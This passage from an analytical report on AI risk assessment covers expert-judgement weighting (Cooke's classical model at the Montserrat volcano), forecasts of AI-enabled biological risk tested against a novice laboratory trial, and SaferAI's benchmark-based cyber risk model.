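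A nuclear plant's owner pays for its own hazard study, just as an AI developer pays for most of its own evaluations, but the owner has to satisfy an agency that can refuse a licence. The owner therefore has a strong reason to invite critics and document their objections. In the United States, a developer doesn't need a licence to release an AI model, so it can skip such a study or disregard the result.

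The time these studies take is another obstacle to using them for AI. The NRC sent its request to reactor owners in 2012, and the studies of earthquake sources for the Diablo Canyon plant in California and the Palo Verde plant in Arizona were not complete until 2015. An AI developer may release several generations of models in three years. The NRC's procedure for updating old studies offers a partial solution. A small team first carries out a Level 1 study with the latest information and compares it with the existing study. The comparison shows whether to keep the old study, revise part of it or replace it. An AI developer could similarly commission a full study of conditions that change slowly, such as how well hospitals protect their computers, and run a quick check for each new model. It would have to decide in advance how large a change in the model's capabilities would make the full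 study out of date.

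## Weighting experts by test questions at the Montserrat volcano

In July 1995 the Soufrière Hills volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat became active after about 400 years of quiet. The volcano takes up a third of the island, which had about 12,000 residents. Scientists had to advise the authorities on which areas to evacuate and who could enter them, but they often disagreed about what the volcano would do next. To combine their opinions, they gave more weight to colleagues who did well on test questions.

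In *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment*, Aspinall (2006) explains why volcanologists wanted a formal procedure. In 1976 the authorities on nearby Guadeloupe evacuated a large population for several months, but the feared eruption never came. The scientists had argued in public, and their field lost credibility. In 1994 Aspinall and Gordon Woo suggested that volcanologists try a method that Roger Cooke and others at Delft University of Technology had developed for the European Space Agency. Montserrat was its first use in a volcanic emergency.

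### The panel and its questions

More than 70 scientists and technical staff helped monitor the volcano over the first ten years, and nearly all of them took part in at least one elicitation. One exercise in March 1996 involved five scientists in Britain and ten staff at the island's observatory. Local technicians answered the same questions as visiting scientists. Aspinall thinks their views would have been ignored in a traditional hierarchy, although some had dealt with the eruption more directly than the visitors had.

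The questions followed an event tree, like those nuclear engineers use. The experts estimated, for example, how likely the volcano's lava dome was to keep growing over the next six months, and how likely it was to collapse. They also estimated where a collapse would send pyroclastic flows, fast avalanches of hot gas and ash that kill almost everyone in their path.

The British government, which is responsible for protecting the islanders from the volcano, later appointed a standing panel. The panel usually met every six months and typically considered 10 to 30 scenarios for the year ahead (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015, *Risk assessment case history*). If anything significant happened at the volcano, the current assessment lapsed and the panel had to update it.

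Observations entered the process in two ways. First, the experts reviewed monitoring data, computer models and the history of similar volcanoes before answering. When they considered how much longer the eruption might last, they knew that 167 earlier eruptions of the same type had lasted five years on average. Each expert decided privately how much such evidence mattered. Analysts then combined the resulting probabilities with census data in a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges. Others could check the record of this second step, but the experts' reasoning in the first was largely unrecorded.

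### What officials received

The first full risk assessment followed a scientific meeting in December 1997. Baxter, Woo and Pomonis (1998), in *Preliminary Assessment of Volcanic Risk on Montserrat*, told the British and Montserrat governments how likely deaths were over the next six months under different policies.

| Where people live | At least 1 death | At least 10 deaths | At least 50 deaths |
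|---|---|---|---|
| As in November 1997 | 9–13% | 1.0–1.5% | 0.3–1.0% |
| Nobody in the exclusion zone | 0.35–0.5% | 0.26–0.35% | 0.2% |
| Everyone in the far north | 0.18–0.22% | 0.10% | 0.03% |

These figures let officials compare policies. Keeping everyone out of the exclusion zone would make a death about 26 times less likely. That ratio might hold even if the scientists had overestimated the chance of an eruption, because the same error would affect every row.

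The figures did not establish how much risk officials should accept. In September 1997, decision-makers were unsure whether the earlier probabilities they had seen meant that the north was "safe". Baxter and his co-authors therefore used broad bands from a scale published by the chief medical officer for England and Wales. A "moderate" risk, for example, meant a yearly chance of death between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The later panel published its reports within a few weeks, but Aspinall and Wadge found no established criteria for tolerable volcanic risk on Montserrat or anywhere else.

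They also found it hard to tell how much the assessments had influenced decisions. Most changes to the zones were consistent with the assessed risk, but they could trace few if any to specific advice. The observatory advised officials from day to day, and officials did not formally tell the panel why they moved a boundary. In June 1997 a pyroclastic flow killed 19 people inside the exclusion zone. The volcano killed nobody in the years covered by the panel's later assessments, although several flows went far enough towards populated areas that they could have killed people if access restrictions had not been updated.

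Aspinall and Wadge checked 110 of the panel's forecasts against what happened. Seventy-five of them concerned threats to life, and 83% of these had a better Brier score than an uninformed baseline forecast. This is weak evidence for the weighting method, because the Brier score is a poor test of forecasts of rare events and nobody compared the weighted forecasts with a simple average of the same experts' forecasts.

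### How the classical model sets the weights

Cooke's method, the classical model, treats each expert as a hypothesis to test, as in classical statistics. The experts answer seed questions. They do not know the answers, but the organisers do or soon will. On Montserrat, one seed question was about the share of deaths worldwide that pyroclastic flows had caused, and another was about the cost of a well-known evacuation. The organisers wrote the questions hastily in the first weeks of the crisis, and meant them to test judgement about hazards more than scientific knowledge.

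For each question, an expert gives three values, the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the true answer is below the first value, a 50% chance that it is below the second and a 95% chance that it is below the third. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers to many questions should fall into the intervals in about those proportions.

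Let p₁ to p₄ be these expected shares, and s₁ to s₄ the observed shares over N seed questions. Then

statistic = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

The part in brackets is the relative information between the two sets of shares, which is zero when they match and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the statistic's p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Analysts calculate it from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

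Suppose two experts, Ann and Ben, each answer ten seed questions. Ann's four intervals contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers. Her relative information is about 0.044, so her statistic is 20 × 0.044, or about 0.9, and her calibration score is about 0.83. This is the highest possible score with ten questions, because 5% of ten is half a question and whole-number counts can't match that exactly. Ben's counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so his statistic is 20 × 0.75, or about 15, and his score is about 0.002. Six of the ten true answers fall outside his 90% ranges, when he should have expected one.

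An expert could be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also has an information score. It compares the expert's intervals with a background range that covers everyone's answers plus a margin at each end. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of the background range that lie in the expert's four intervals, then for one question

information = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

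The information score is the average over the questions. Suppose the background range is 0 to 100. If Ann's three values are always 25, 50 and 75, she scores about 0.37. If Ben's are 35, 50 and 65, he scores about 0.79.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score. The product is about 0.30 for Ann and 0.0014 for Ben, so Ann gets about 200 times as much weight even though Ben's ranges are narrower. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight, and a cut-off of 0.05 would exclude Ben. The cut-off helps make honesty the best strategy in the long run. The analysts then take the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

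### How much depends on the analyst

A few seed questions can produce huge differences in weight. On Montserrat, the highest weight was 48,000 times the lowest. Aspinall reduced the ratio to 27 to 1 by calculating the scores as if there had been only a third as many questions. This made the weights easier for the people involved to accept and widened the panel's combined range. But it also meant that whether an expert counted could depend on a setting chosen by the analyst. The same adjustment would raise Ben's calibration score from 0.002 to about 0.17, which is above the cut-off.

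Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, recommend this adjustment only for comparing studies with different numbers of seed questions. They think equal weights will probably work much better if all the experts are poorly calibrated. They also warn against reading much into small differences. In one of their examples, two experts give identical ranges for ten questions, but one has exactly the right median for four. That expert's calibration score is 0.39, while the other's is 0.83, because an exact hit counts as falling in the lower of the two middle intervals. Hanea and Nane would call both experts well calibrated, but the weighting formula would give the higher-scoring one about twice the weight.

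### Whether performance weights beat equal weights

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, collected 49 studies that used the classical model after 2006. Only 133 of the 516 experts had a calibration score above 0.05, but most panels included at least one who did, which is why someone might want to weight experts.

Performance weights generally scored higher than equal weights in-sample, but this comparison is biased because it tests the weights on the same seed questions used to set them. For an out-of-sample test, the researchers set the weights with about 80% of the seed questions and scored the result on the rest. With ten questions, for example, they tried all 45 ways of choosing eight and averaged the scores. Performance weights had the higher combined score (calibration times information) in 42 of the 49 studies.

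Performance weighting had a higher combined score than equal weighting because it gave narrower ranges, but it was less well calibrated. Out of sample, its average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. Narrower ranges help with planning, but in a safety decision a narrow range that misses a dangerous value can be worse than a wide one that includes it.

The weights can also be unstable. In a study of melting ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, eight experts received some weight in at least one of the 560 possible splits of the questions. Seven of them received anywhere from none of the weight to all of it, depending on which questions the researchers used. Cooke and colleagues accept that such tests support the method in general, but not the weights in a particular study.

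Their main answer to critics such as Winkler and colleagues, who doubt that performance weights have an advantage, is that experts differ in skill. They randomly swapped answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If the differences between experts were only luck, the real panels should have looked like the scrambled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was above the 95th percentile of the scrambled panels. Chance would produce two or three such cases. They argue that this undermines equal weighting, which they think assumes that the differences are noise.

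Someone can accept that experts differ and still prefer equal weights, because ten test questions may measure the differences too poorly for the weights to help. Clemen's review, which favoured simple averages, is compatible with Cooke's results. Hanea and Nane report that equal weights often do well for best estimates, while performance weights are better at expressing uncertainty.

The way analysts combine answers can matter more than the weights. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends of the ranges gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging their probability distributions keeps most of the probability in the two original ranges. In the 49 studies, the error from averaging the experts' medians with equal weights was about 1.58 times the error from using the median of the performance-weighted distribution. It was about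 1.29 times the error from using the median of the equally weighted distribution, so analysts could get a good part of the gain without weighting experts by performance.

Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, found the same pattern with another measure. Averaging the medians gave a mean error of almost 1,500 times the true value, because a few very large errors dominated the average. Combining distributions reduced this to 3.8 times with equal weights and 2.2 times with performance weights. These figures come from the same 49 studies, so they are not an independent test. In a new analysis of 40 larger panels, Cooke found that adding experts did not reduce the error of averaged medians and that agreement within a panel did not predict its performance.

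### Seed questions for AI risk

Performance weights are useful only if experts who do well on the seed questions also do well on the real ones. Hanea and Nane prefer seed questions on the same subject as the real ones, with answers that become known soon after the elicitation. Questions on a related subject, with answers that already exist, are the least useful. Seed questions should also have the same format as the real ones and require reasoning under uncertainty rather than recall.

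By these standards, asking AI experts for an old model's published benchmark score would be a poor choice. Better questions might include:

- how many novices with access to a model will complete a laboratory task in an unpublished trial
- what share of an unreleased set of hacking tasks a new model will solve
- how many accounts a developer will ban for attempted malware production over the next three months
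- what share of employees will click on AI-written messages in a phishing exercise that is still under way.

They each test knowledge of a different step between a model's capability and harm, so giving each expert a single weight for the whole assessment could mislead. Hanea and Nane suggest a separate panel for each field, with its own seed questions, if the organisers can afford it.

Good seed questions are hardest to find for the rarest harms, since an expert's record of judging frequent events such as fraud may not carry over to them. The Montserrat scientists had a similar problem when they considered an explosion 250 times the size of the largest so far, because nothing of that size had happened on the island before. The seed questions could show which experts were realistic about the limits of their knowledge, but not who was right about that explosion.

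Another difficulty is that an AI developer may want the probability of a single event, such as a catastrophe within a year, whereas nearly all applications of the classical model concern quantities. Hanea and Nane say that scoring event probabilities takes many more seed questions than scoring quantities, and they advise against mixing the two. Organisers could ask for frequencies where that makes sense, such as how many of 1,000 attempted attacks would succeed.

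Developers could base suitable seed questions on their unpublished test results and usage data. But their staff may know the answers, and whoever chooses the questions can favour particular experts. An outside organiser could reduce both problems by drawing questions at random from a large pool and excluding anyone who had seen the data. Waiting for new results, such as those of a laboratory trial, would be safer but slower. Researchers have already used one such trial to score forecasts of how much AI would help novices.

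## Forecasts of AI-enabled biological risk and a laboratory trial that tested them

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has twice asked experts how likely a man-made epidemic is and how AI might change the odds. The second time, it also asked them to predict the result of a laboratory trial whose findings were due soon, so part of their reasoning could be scored against the outcome.

### What the panel estimated

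*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) summarises a survey of 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. Twenty-seven of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest knew one of the two. The generalists had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

FRI asked everyone for the probability that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. It then asked how their answer would change in 13 scenarios where language models had reached a given level of ability, and how it would change under various safeguards. The table gives the median expert's answers to four of these questions.

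| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| A model matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The generalists gave similar answers. Since the epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, an annual risk of 0.3% means at least 300 expected deaths a year, and 1.5% means at least 1,500.

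The safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk that AI causes in the influenza scenario. But no developer could claim that reduction for its own model, because each developer controls only its own part of the safeguards. The 0.4% forecast assumes that the most capable models are all closed, meaning that nobody outside the company can download and modify them, and that developers protect them against jailbreaking, the use of tricks to get past a model's refusals. It also assumes that major economies require DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders.

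The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. Half of all non-experts being able to make a dangerous virus seems more alarming than a model scoring high on a test, yet the median risk estimate for it is slightly lower. The experts may have thought that a model good enough to match the virologists could help with worse things than influenza. Or they may have answered any worrying scenario with a number considerably higher than 0.3%, in which case the difference between 1.25% and 1.5% means little.

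### From a test result to a risk estimate

These answers are conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume some other event happens. Tests measure what a model can do but not how much risk that creates, which conditional forecasts can estimate. If a panel has already estimated the risk given a certain test result, an assessor who sees that result can look up the estimate.

Moving from 0.3% to 1.5% multiplies the odds by about five, so the panel in effect supplied a likelihood ratio for the test, as used in Bayes' rule. The panel did this in advance, so a developer that had accepted its numbers beforehand would find it awkward to argue, once its model passed, that the test had never mattered.

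An expert's baseline and conditional forecasts have to fit together:

baseline risk = P(result) × risk with the result + P(no result) × risk without it

Suppose one expert gives both median answers, a baseline risk of 0.3% and a risk of 1.5% if a model reaches the result, and thinks the risk would be 0.25% if no model reached it. Then the expert must have given the result a 4% chance, because 0.04 × 1.5% + 0.96 × 0.25% = 0.3%. Even if the expert thought the risk without the result was zero, the chance couldn't be above 20%, because 0.2 × 1.5% = 0.3%. Organisers can check each expert's answers this way. The check is only a rough guide to the medians, since the median answers to different questions may come from different people.

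FRI asked experts to forecast the risk assuming that a model reached the result by early 2026. If that happened, AI was probably advancing faster than they expected in other ways too, and several companies would soon have similar models. The 1.5% forecast includes the effects of these developments, so a developer could not assume that holding back its own model would return the risk to 0.3%. For a release decision, the relevant number is how much the developer's own model changes the risk, which a conditional forecast doesn't isolate.

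### A result that came five years early

Most of the experts expected models to reach the abilities in the scenarios between 2030 and 2040. FRI then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to give the troubleshooting test to teams of virologists. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had already matched the best of five teams, which most participants in the forecast had not expected until after 2030. FRI thinks models had probably also reached another of the listed abilities, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

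Anyone who applied the conditional forecast mechanically would now have put the risk at 1.5%. The accuracy of that estimate depended on whether a model that does well on the test can also help someone do the laboratory work. The test consists of questions, but making a virus also requires manual skill and the ability to recognise bad advice.

### The laboratory trial

Active Site, a research non-profit, tested this in the summer of 2025 in a trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety filters were off. Over eight weeks, participants spent up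 to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks. They received the materials and a goal for each task, but no instructions. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks that together stand in for making a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed all three (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with models (5.2%). The P-value was 0.759, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about three times in four.

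With so few successes, the trial could have missed a real effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and a trial of this size would very probably have detected that difference. At the rates they observed, it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues therefore looked for an effect in the separate tasks, where more people succeeded. The group with AI models did better on four of the five. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. The researchers then fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences between participants. They estimated an uplift of 1.42 times for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. An average effect above 2.6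 times is therefore unlikely, while a modest benefit is more likely than not. They chose this analysis after seeing the data and finding so few successes in the main analysis, so it is weaker evidence than a planned result would be.

The trial also shows why multiplying the success rates of separate steps is risky. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives success rates of 69%, 16% and 18% on the core tasks for people with models. If success at each task were independent, about 2% of this group would have completed all three, but 5.2% did. The corresponding figures for the group without models are 1.2% and 6.6%. Multiplying the three rates would therefore have underestimated the number of novices who completed all three tasks by a factor of between two and six. One reason for the gap is that people had to succeed at growing cells before they could attempt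 to produce a virus. Another is presumably that some novices were better at this kind of work.

In some ways the trial was easier than a real attack, because Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment, simplified some of the work and never asked participants to join the steps into a single project. But the results may understate what the models could do. Participants had only four hours of training in using them, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. However, those who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

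### Who predicted the result

Before anyone knew the outcome, FRI asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The last column shows the uplift implied by each pair of medians, calculated by dividing the third column by the second.

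| Median forecast | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The median biosecurity expert's forecast fell between those of the other two groups. The forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed, and most of them overestimated how much the models would help. If the panel's median forecast of 27% had been right, about 21 people in the group with models would have completed the core tasks. Four did, a shortfall that is very hard to explain by chance.

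The ordering of the groups is less certain. When Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else, the P-values were 0.065 for the forecasts with models and 0.179 for those without. For superforecasters against all the domain experts, they were 0.239 and 0.727. None is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers also repeatedly resampled the respondents to see how much the ordering depended on who took part. Superforecasters had the lowest medians and virologists the highest in over 75% of these samples. That makes the ordering likely, but it comes from one trial and 17 virologists.

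How the two groups compare also depends on what is scored. The superforecasters were much closer on the two success rates. But the virologists' medians imply that models multiply a novice's chance of success by 1.3, close to the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues' statistical model gives for the three core tasks. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling, which the trial was too small to rule out. The virologists seem to have been badly wrong about how often novices succeed, but perhaps not so wrong about how much models help them. Dividing one median by another is crude, since no single virologist need have held both views. A developer using this trial to choose its forecasters would first have to decide whether it needed forecasts of success rates or of how much models multiply them.

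Knowledge of laboratory work helped less than might have been expected. Rae and Alexander argue that experts deserve special trust about well-understood local mechanisms, which would seem to favour virologists on a question about the laboratory. But the question was about beginners, and virologists spend most of their time among trained people. Hong and colleagues consulted experts and ran a pilot when they planned the trial, but they still overestimated how well the group with models would do, and by more than the panel did. They also underestimated the novices without a model, far more of whom managed to grow cells than they had anticipated.

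### What the result did to the risk estimates

Parry and colleagues also asked about the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their definition was slightly broader than the first study's because it included outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage even if fewer than 100,000 people die. It covered accidents as well as attacks. Before the trial result, the median answer was 0.3%. A quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%, so answers in the middle half differed by a factor of up to 200.

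FRI conducted this survey some months after o3 had matched the virologists. If people had updated as the first panel's conditional forecast implied, the median should have been nearer 1.5%, but it was the same as the old baseline. The two panels had different members, and some respondents may not have known about o3's result. People may also respond less to an actual test score than they say they will when asked to imagine it. The conditional forecasts were supposed to save an assessor from having to judge the risk again after such a result, so it is unfortunate that FRI did not put the same questions to the same people.

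Three months after the first round, FRI told respondents the trial's result, and 65 of the 77 answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and from 0.18% to 0.10% among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's result best (ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts).

The range of answers also became much narrower. Parry and colleagues suggest that this reflects greater consensus after respondents saw the trial result and one another's forecasts. The trial result was evidence about novices in a laboratory, while the other forecasts were the kind of feedback that makes Delphi panels converge. Showing half of the panel only the trial result would have separated their effects.

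FRI had also asked respondents how they would estimate the risk if the trial were repeated in 2026 with newer models and had a different result. If 25% of the group with models succeeded and 5% of the group without, their median estimate of outbreak risk would be 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%. The respondents evidently thought that laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles, because a fivefold uplift in the trial only doubled their median estimate.

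A developer could turn these answers into an if-then commitment. If it had promised to add safeguards once the estimated risk passed 1%, it would have to act when about 38% of novices with models succeeded, assuming the risk rises linearly between the two hypothetical results. An outsider could check whether a published trial had reached 38%, but not whether the panel was right to associate that result with a 1% risk.

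### Two errors and their effect on a decision

Forecasters in one study underestimated how well models would do on a test, and forecasters in the other overestimated how useful models would be in a laboratory. The panels were different, so the same people did not necessarily make both mistakes, but the mistakes could have the same cause. Someone who thinks a troubleshooting test requires real laboratory understanding will expect models to take years to pass it, and will expect a model that passes to be very useful in a laboratory.

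A developer might have a rule to hold back any model if the yearly risk of an epidemic is above 1%. For simplicity, this rule uses the total risk, not just the part the model adds.

1. Early in 2025 it consults the first panel. The risk is 0.3%, and the worrying test result is at least five years away. It releases its models and gives safeguards a low priority.
2. In April 2025 it learns that a model has matched the virologists. The conditional forecast is 1.5%, so it stops its next release. Its safeguards are not ready, because it expected to have until 2030.
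3. In early 2026 it reads the trial and the revised forecasts. The risk is 0.2%, so it releases the model.

The developer has reversed its decision twice in about a year, mostly because of what it learned about the forecasters' assumptions. At first, the experts' two errors partly cancelled out. They gave too low a chance to an event whose importance they may have overestimated, so their baseline was close to the one a better-informed panel later gave. An estimate like this can appear sound until someone corrects only one of the errors.

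The two errors would have harmed different people. The mistake about timing leaves a developer without protection when it needs it, which mostly harms the public. The mistake about practical help delays a useful model or makes it refuse legitimate questions from biologists, which mainly harms the developer and its customers. Anyone who thinks an epidemic is far worse than a delay should worry more about the first mistake, but a developer that has stopped a release for what later looks like no good reason may find it harder to stop another.

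Luca Righetti, who co-authored the trial, suggests a way to deal with both in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. He separates when companies should start building safeguards from when those safeguards must work reliably. Recent filters against misuse probably took teams of engineers months to build, so he thinks companies should have them ready before a trial shows that they are needed. A benchmark result is enough evidence to start that work, even if it is poor evidence for an estimate of 1.5%. The same distinction would apply to the biological thresholds that developers set for themselves.

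### Newer models and newer trials

Language models clearly gave novices much more help with on-screen biology problems, the kind that benchmarks contain, than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The bottom of that interval is slightly above the top of the interval for a typical laboratory task, although the computer study measured correct answers and the laboratory trial measured finished work.

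Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by practice and can't easily put into words, was only part of what held the novices back. It is a common explanation, and if it were the whole explanation, better models might not help novices much. For *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND, they read the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. The group with models did worst, relative to the other group, at assembling DNA. Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 people in that group as asking for the right materials for this task, but only 29 of them went on to use a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. Success at the hands-on part may therefore have been as high as 41%, about twice what the original records suggested.

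Many of the others had followed incorrect advice from a model. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect that future trials could find more uplift. A reanalysis cannot show how many of the 31 people with unworkable plans would have succeeded with better advice, since they might have failed later for other reasons. SecureBio's Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on inexperience as a protection.

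This casts doubt on FRI's latest forecasts. After learning the 2025 result, the median respondent expected 7% of novices with models to complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Half of the answers for 2026 were between 6% and 7.5%, a narrow range for a group that had just been wrong by a factor of five. If bad advice caused many of the failures and newer models give better advice, these forecasts may be too low. The panel, which had first overestimated how much models help in practice, would then have underestimated it by assuming that one result from mid-2025 would largely hold for later models.

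Active Site intends to repeat the trial. The first one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and the companies released four new leading models while it was running. Righetti does not think every model can have its own trial. He proposes running one about every six months with several models at once, and using the results to interpret the benchmark scores of models released in between. He adds that this makes sense only if a developer can tighten its safeguards after release. A developer can do that with a model that runs on its own servers, but if people have already downloaded the model, a trial that finds a large uplift six months later comes too late.

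## A cyber risk model built from benchmark scores and expert panels

The biology panels estimated the risk of an epidemic directly from a test result. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has tried to link test results to the risk from cyberattacks in smaller steps. It divides an attack into parts, asks experts how an AI model with a given benchmark score would change each part, and multiplies the answers to get the expected damage per year.

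### The pilot

In SaferAI's first scenario, a criminal group gets into a large American company's network with targeted emails, installs malicious software, and then steals data or demands money. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely the group was to succeed at just one step, making and deploying the software. Professional forecasters in another study had put that chance at 25% without AI.

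The researchers used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, to describe what an imagined AI model could do. Each puzzle lists the time the fastest human team took to solve it, which is a rough measure of difficulty. They chose five puzzles with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if that puzzle was the hardest their AI model could solve.

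The researchers invited 20 experts. Eleven accepted, but two of those could not attend and two left halfway through. The researchers then excluded two who had misread the question, so only five people's answers remain for the three hardest puzzles. The workshop was a compressed version of the IDEA protocol that lasted two hours, with 15 minutes per puzzle.

The experts thought the AI models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, would raise the criminals' chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. They estimated that a model that could solve nearly all the Cybench puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

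That last range is wide mainly because the panel's two groups reached different conclusions. The organisers had split the panel to keep the discussions manageable. The table gives the average of each group's revised estimates.

| Fastest human time for the hardest puzzle solved | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours | 58% | 33% |
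| 5.5 hours | 72% | 38% |

Group A reasoned that an AI model that solves hard technical puzzles would greatly help the many criminal groups with limited skills. Group B argued that a real attack involves many connected problems, unlike a tidy, isolated puzzle, and that few criminals know how to get the best out of an AI model.

Members of each group mostly agreed with each other. On the hardest puzzle, Group A's revised answers were 70%, 70% and 75%, and both of Group B's were 38%. If the organisers had run only one group, they would have reported a narrow range around 72% or around 38%, without learning that a similar group could give an answer about half or twice as high. Discussion seems to have contributed to this pattern. A member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about whether a puzzle was hard and more about whether it resembled a real network.

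Murray and colleagues conclude that adding more puzzles to benchmarks would not settle the groups' disagreement, which was about what solving puzzles implies. Uplift trials would address that question directly. The pilot also had some avoidable problems. Experts asked how well the company defended itself, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. Some felt pushed to raise their estimates with each puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

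### From one step to nine scenarios

In December 2025 SaferAI and its collaborators published a much larger risk model. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it. The method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. There were 560 possible combinations, from which the researchers selected nine, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.
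2. Break each scenario into factors that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help.
4. Choose the benchmarks that will represent an AI model's abilities.
5. Ask experts what value each factor would take at several levels of benchmark performance.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation.

Every scenario has the same four factors:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

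The third factor is itself a product. The researchers divide each attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 categories. As in a nuclear engineer's event tree, the probability of each stage assumes success at the one before:

P(success) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × … × P(stage n | stage n−1)

Only the previous stage needs to be mentioned because any failure ends the attack, so an attacker who has passed stage 3 must also have passed stages 1 and 2. If attackers can try two routes and need only one to work, their chance of success is a + b − ab, where a and b are the chances for each route and the routes succeed or fail independently. For example, routes with chances of 20% and 10% give 28%.

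The baseline figures in step 3 come from sources such as past incidents, police and government reports, and security companies. These sources are patchy because criminals don't publish their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks. An outside specialist reviewed each baseline. To test whether the review would catch mistakes, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they gave to one reviewer, along with the reasons for those three. He objected to all three. This suggests that review can catch gross errors, but the test involved only one person, and reviewers who see a finished estimate may still shift their own judgement towards it.

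For step 4, the researchers looked at 24 benchmarks and rejected all but two, often because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI model to mark the answers. The two they kept were Cybench and BountyBench, which consists of 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. They matched each factor to whichever of the two seemed more relevant. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so the estimated effect of AI on phishing depends on experts' guesses about what else an AI model that is good at technical puzzles could do.

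### The panel and the simulation

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company. The scenario had ten factors and five levels of benchmark performance, so each expert made 50 estimates in the IDEA protocol's four-part format. They did this twice, with an online discussion led by superforecasters in between.

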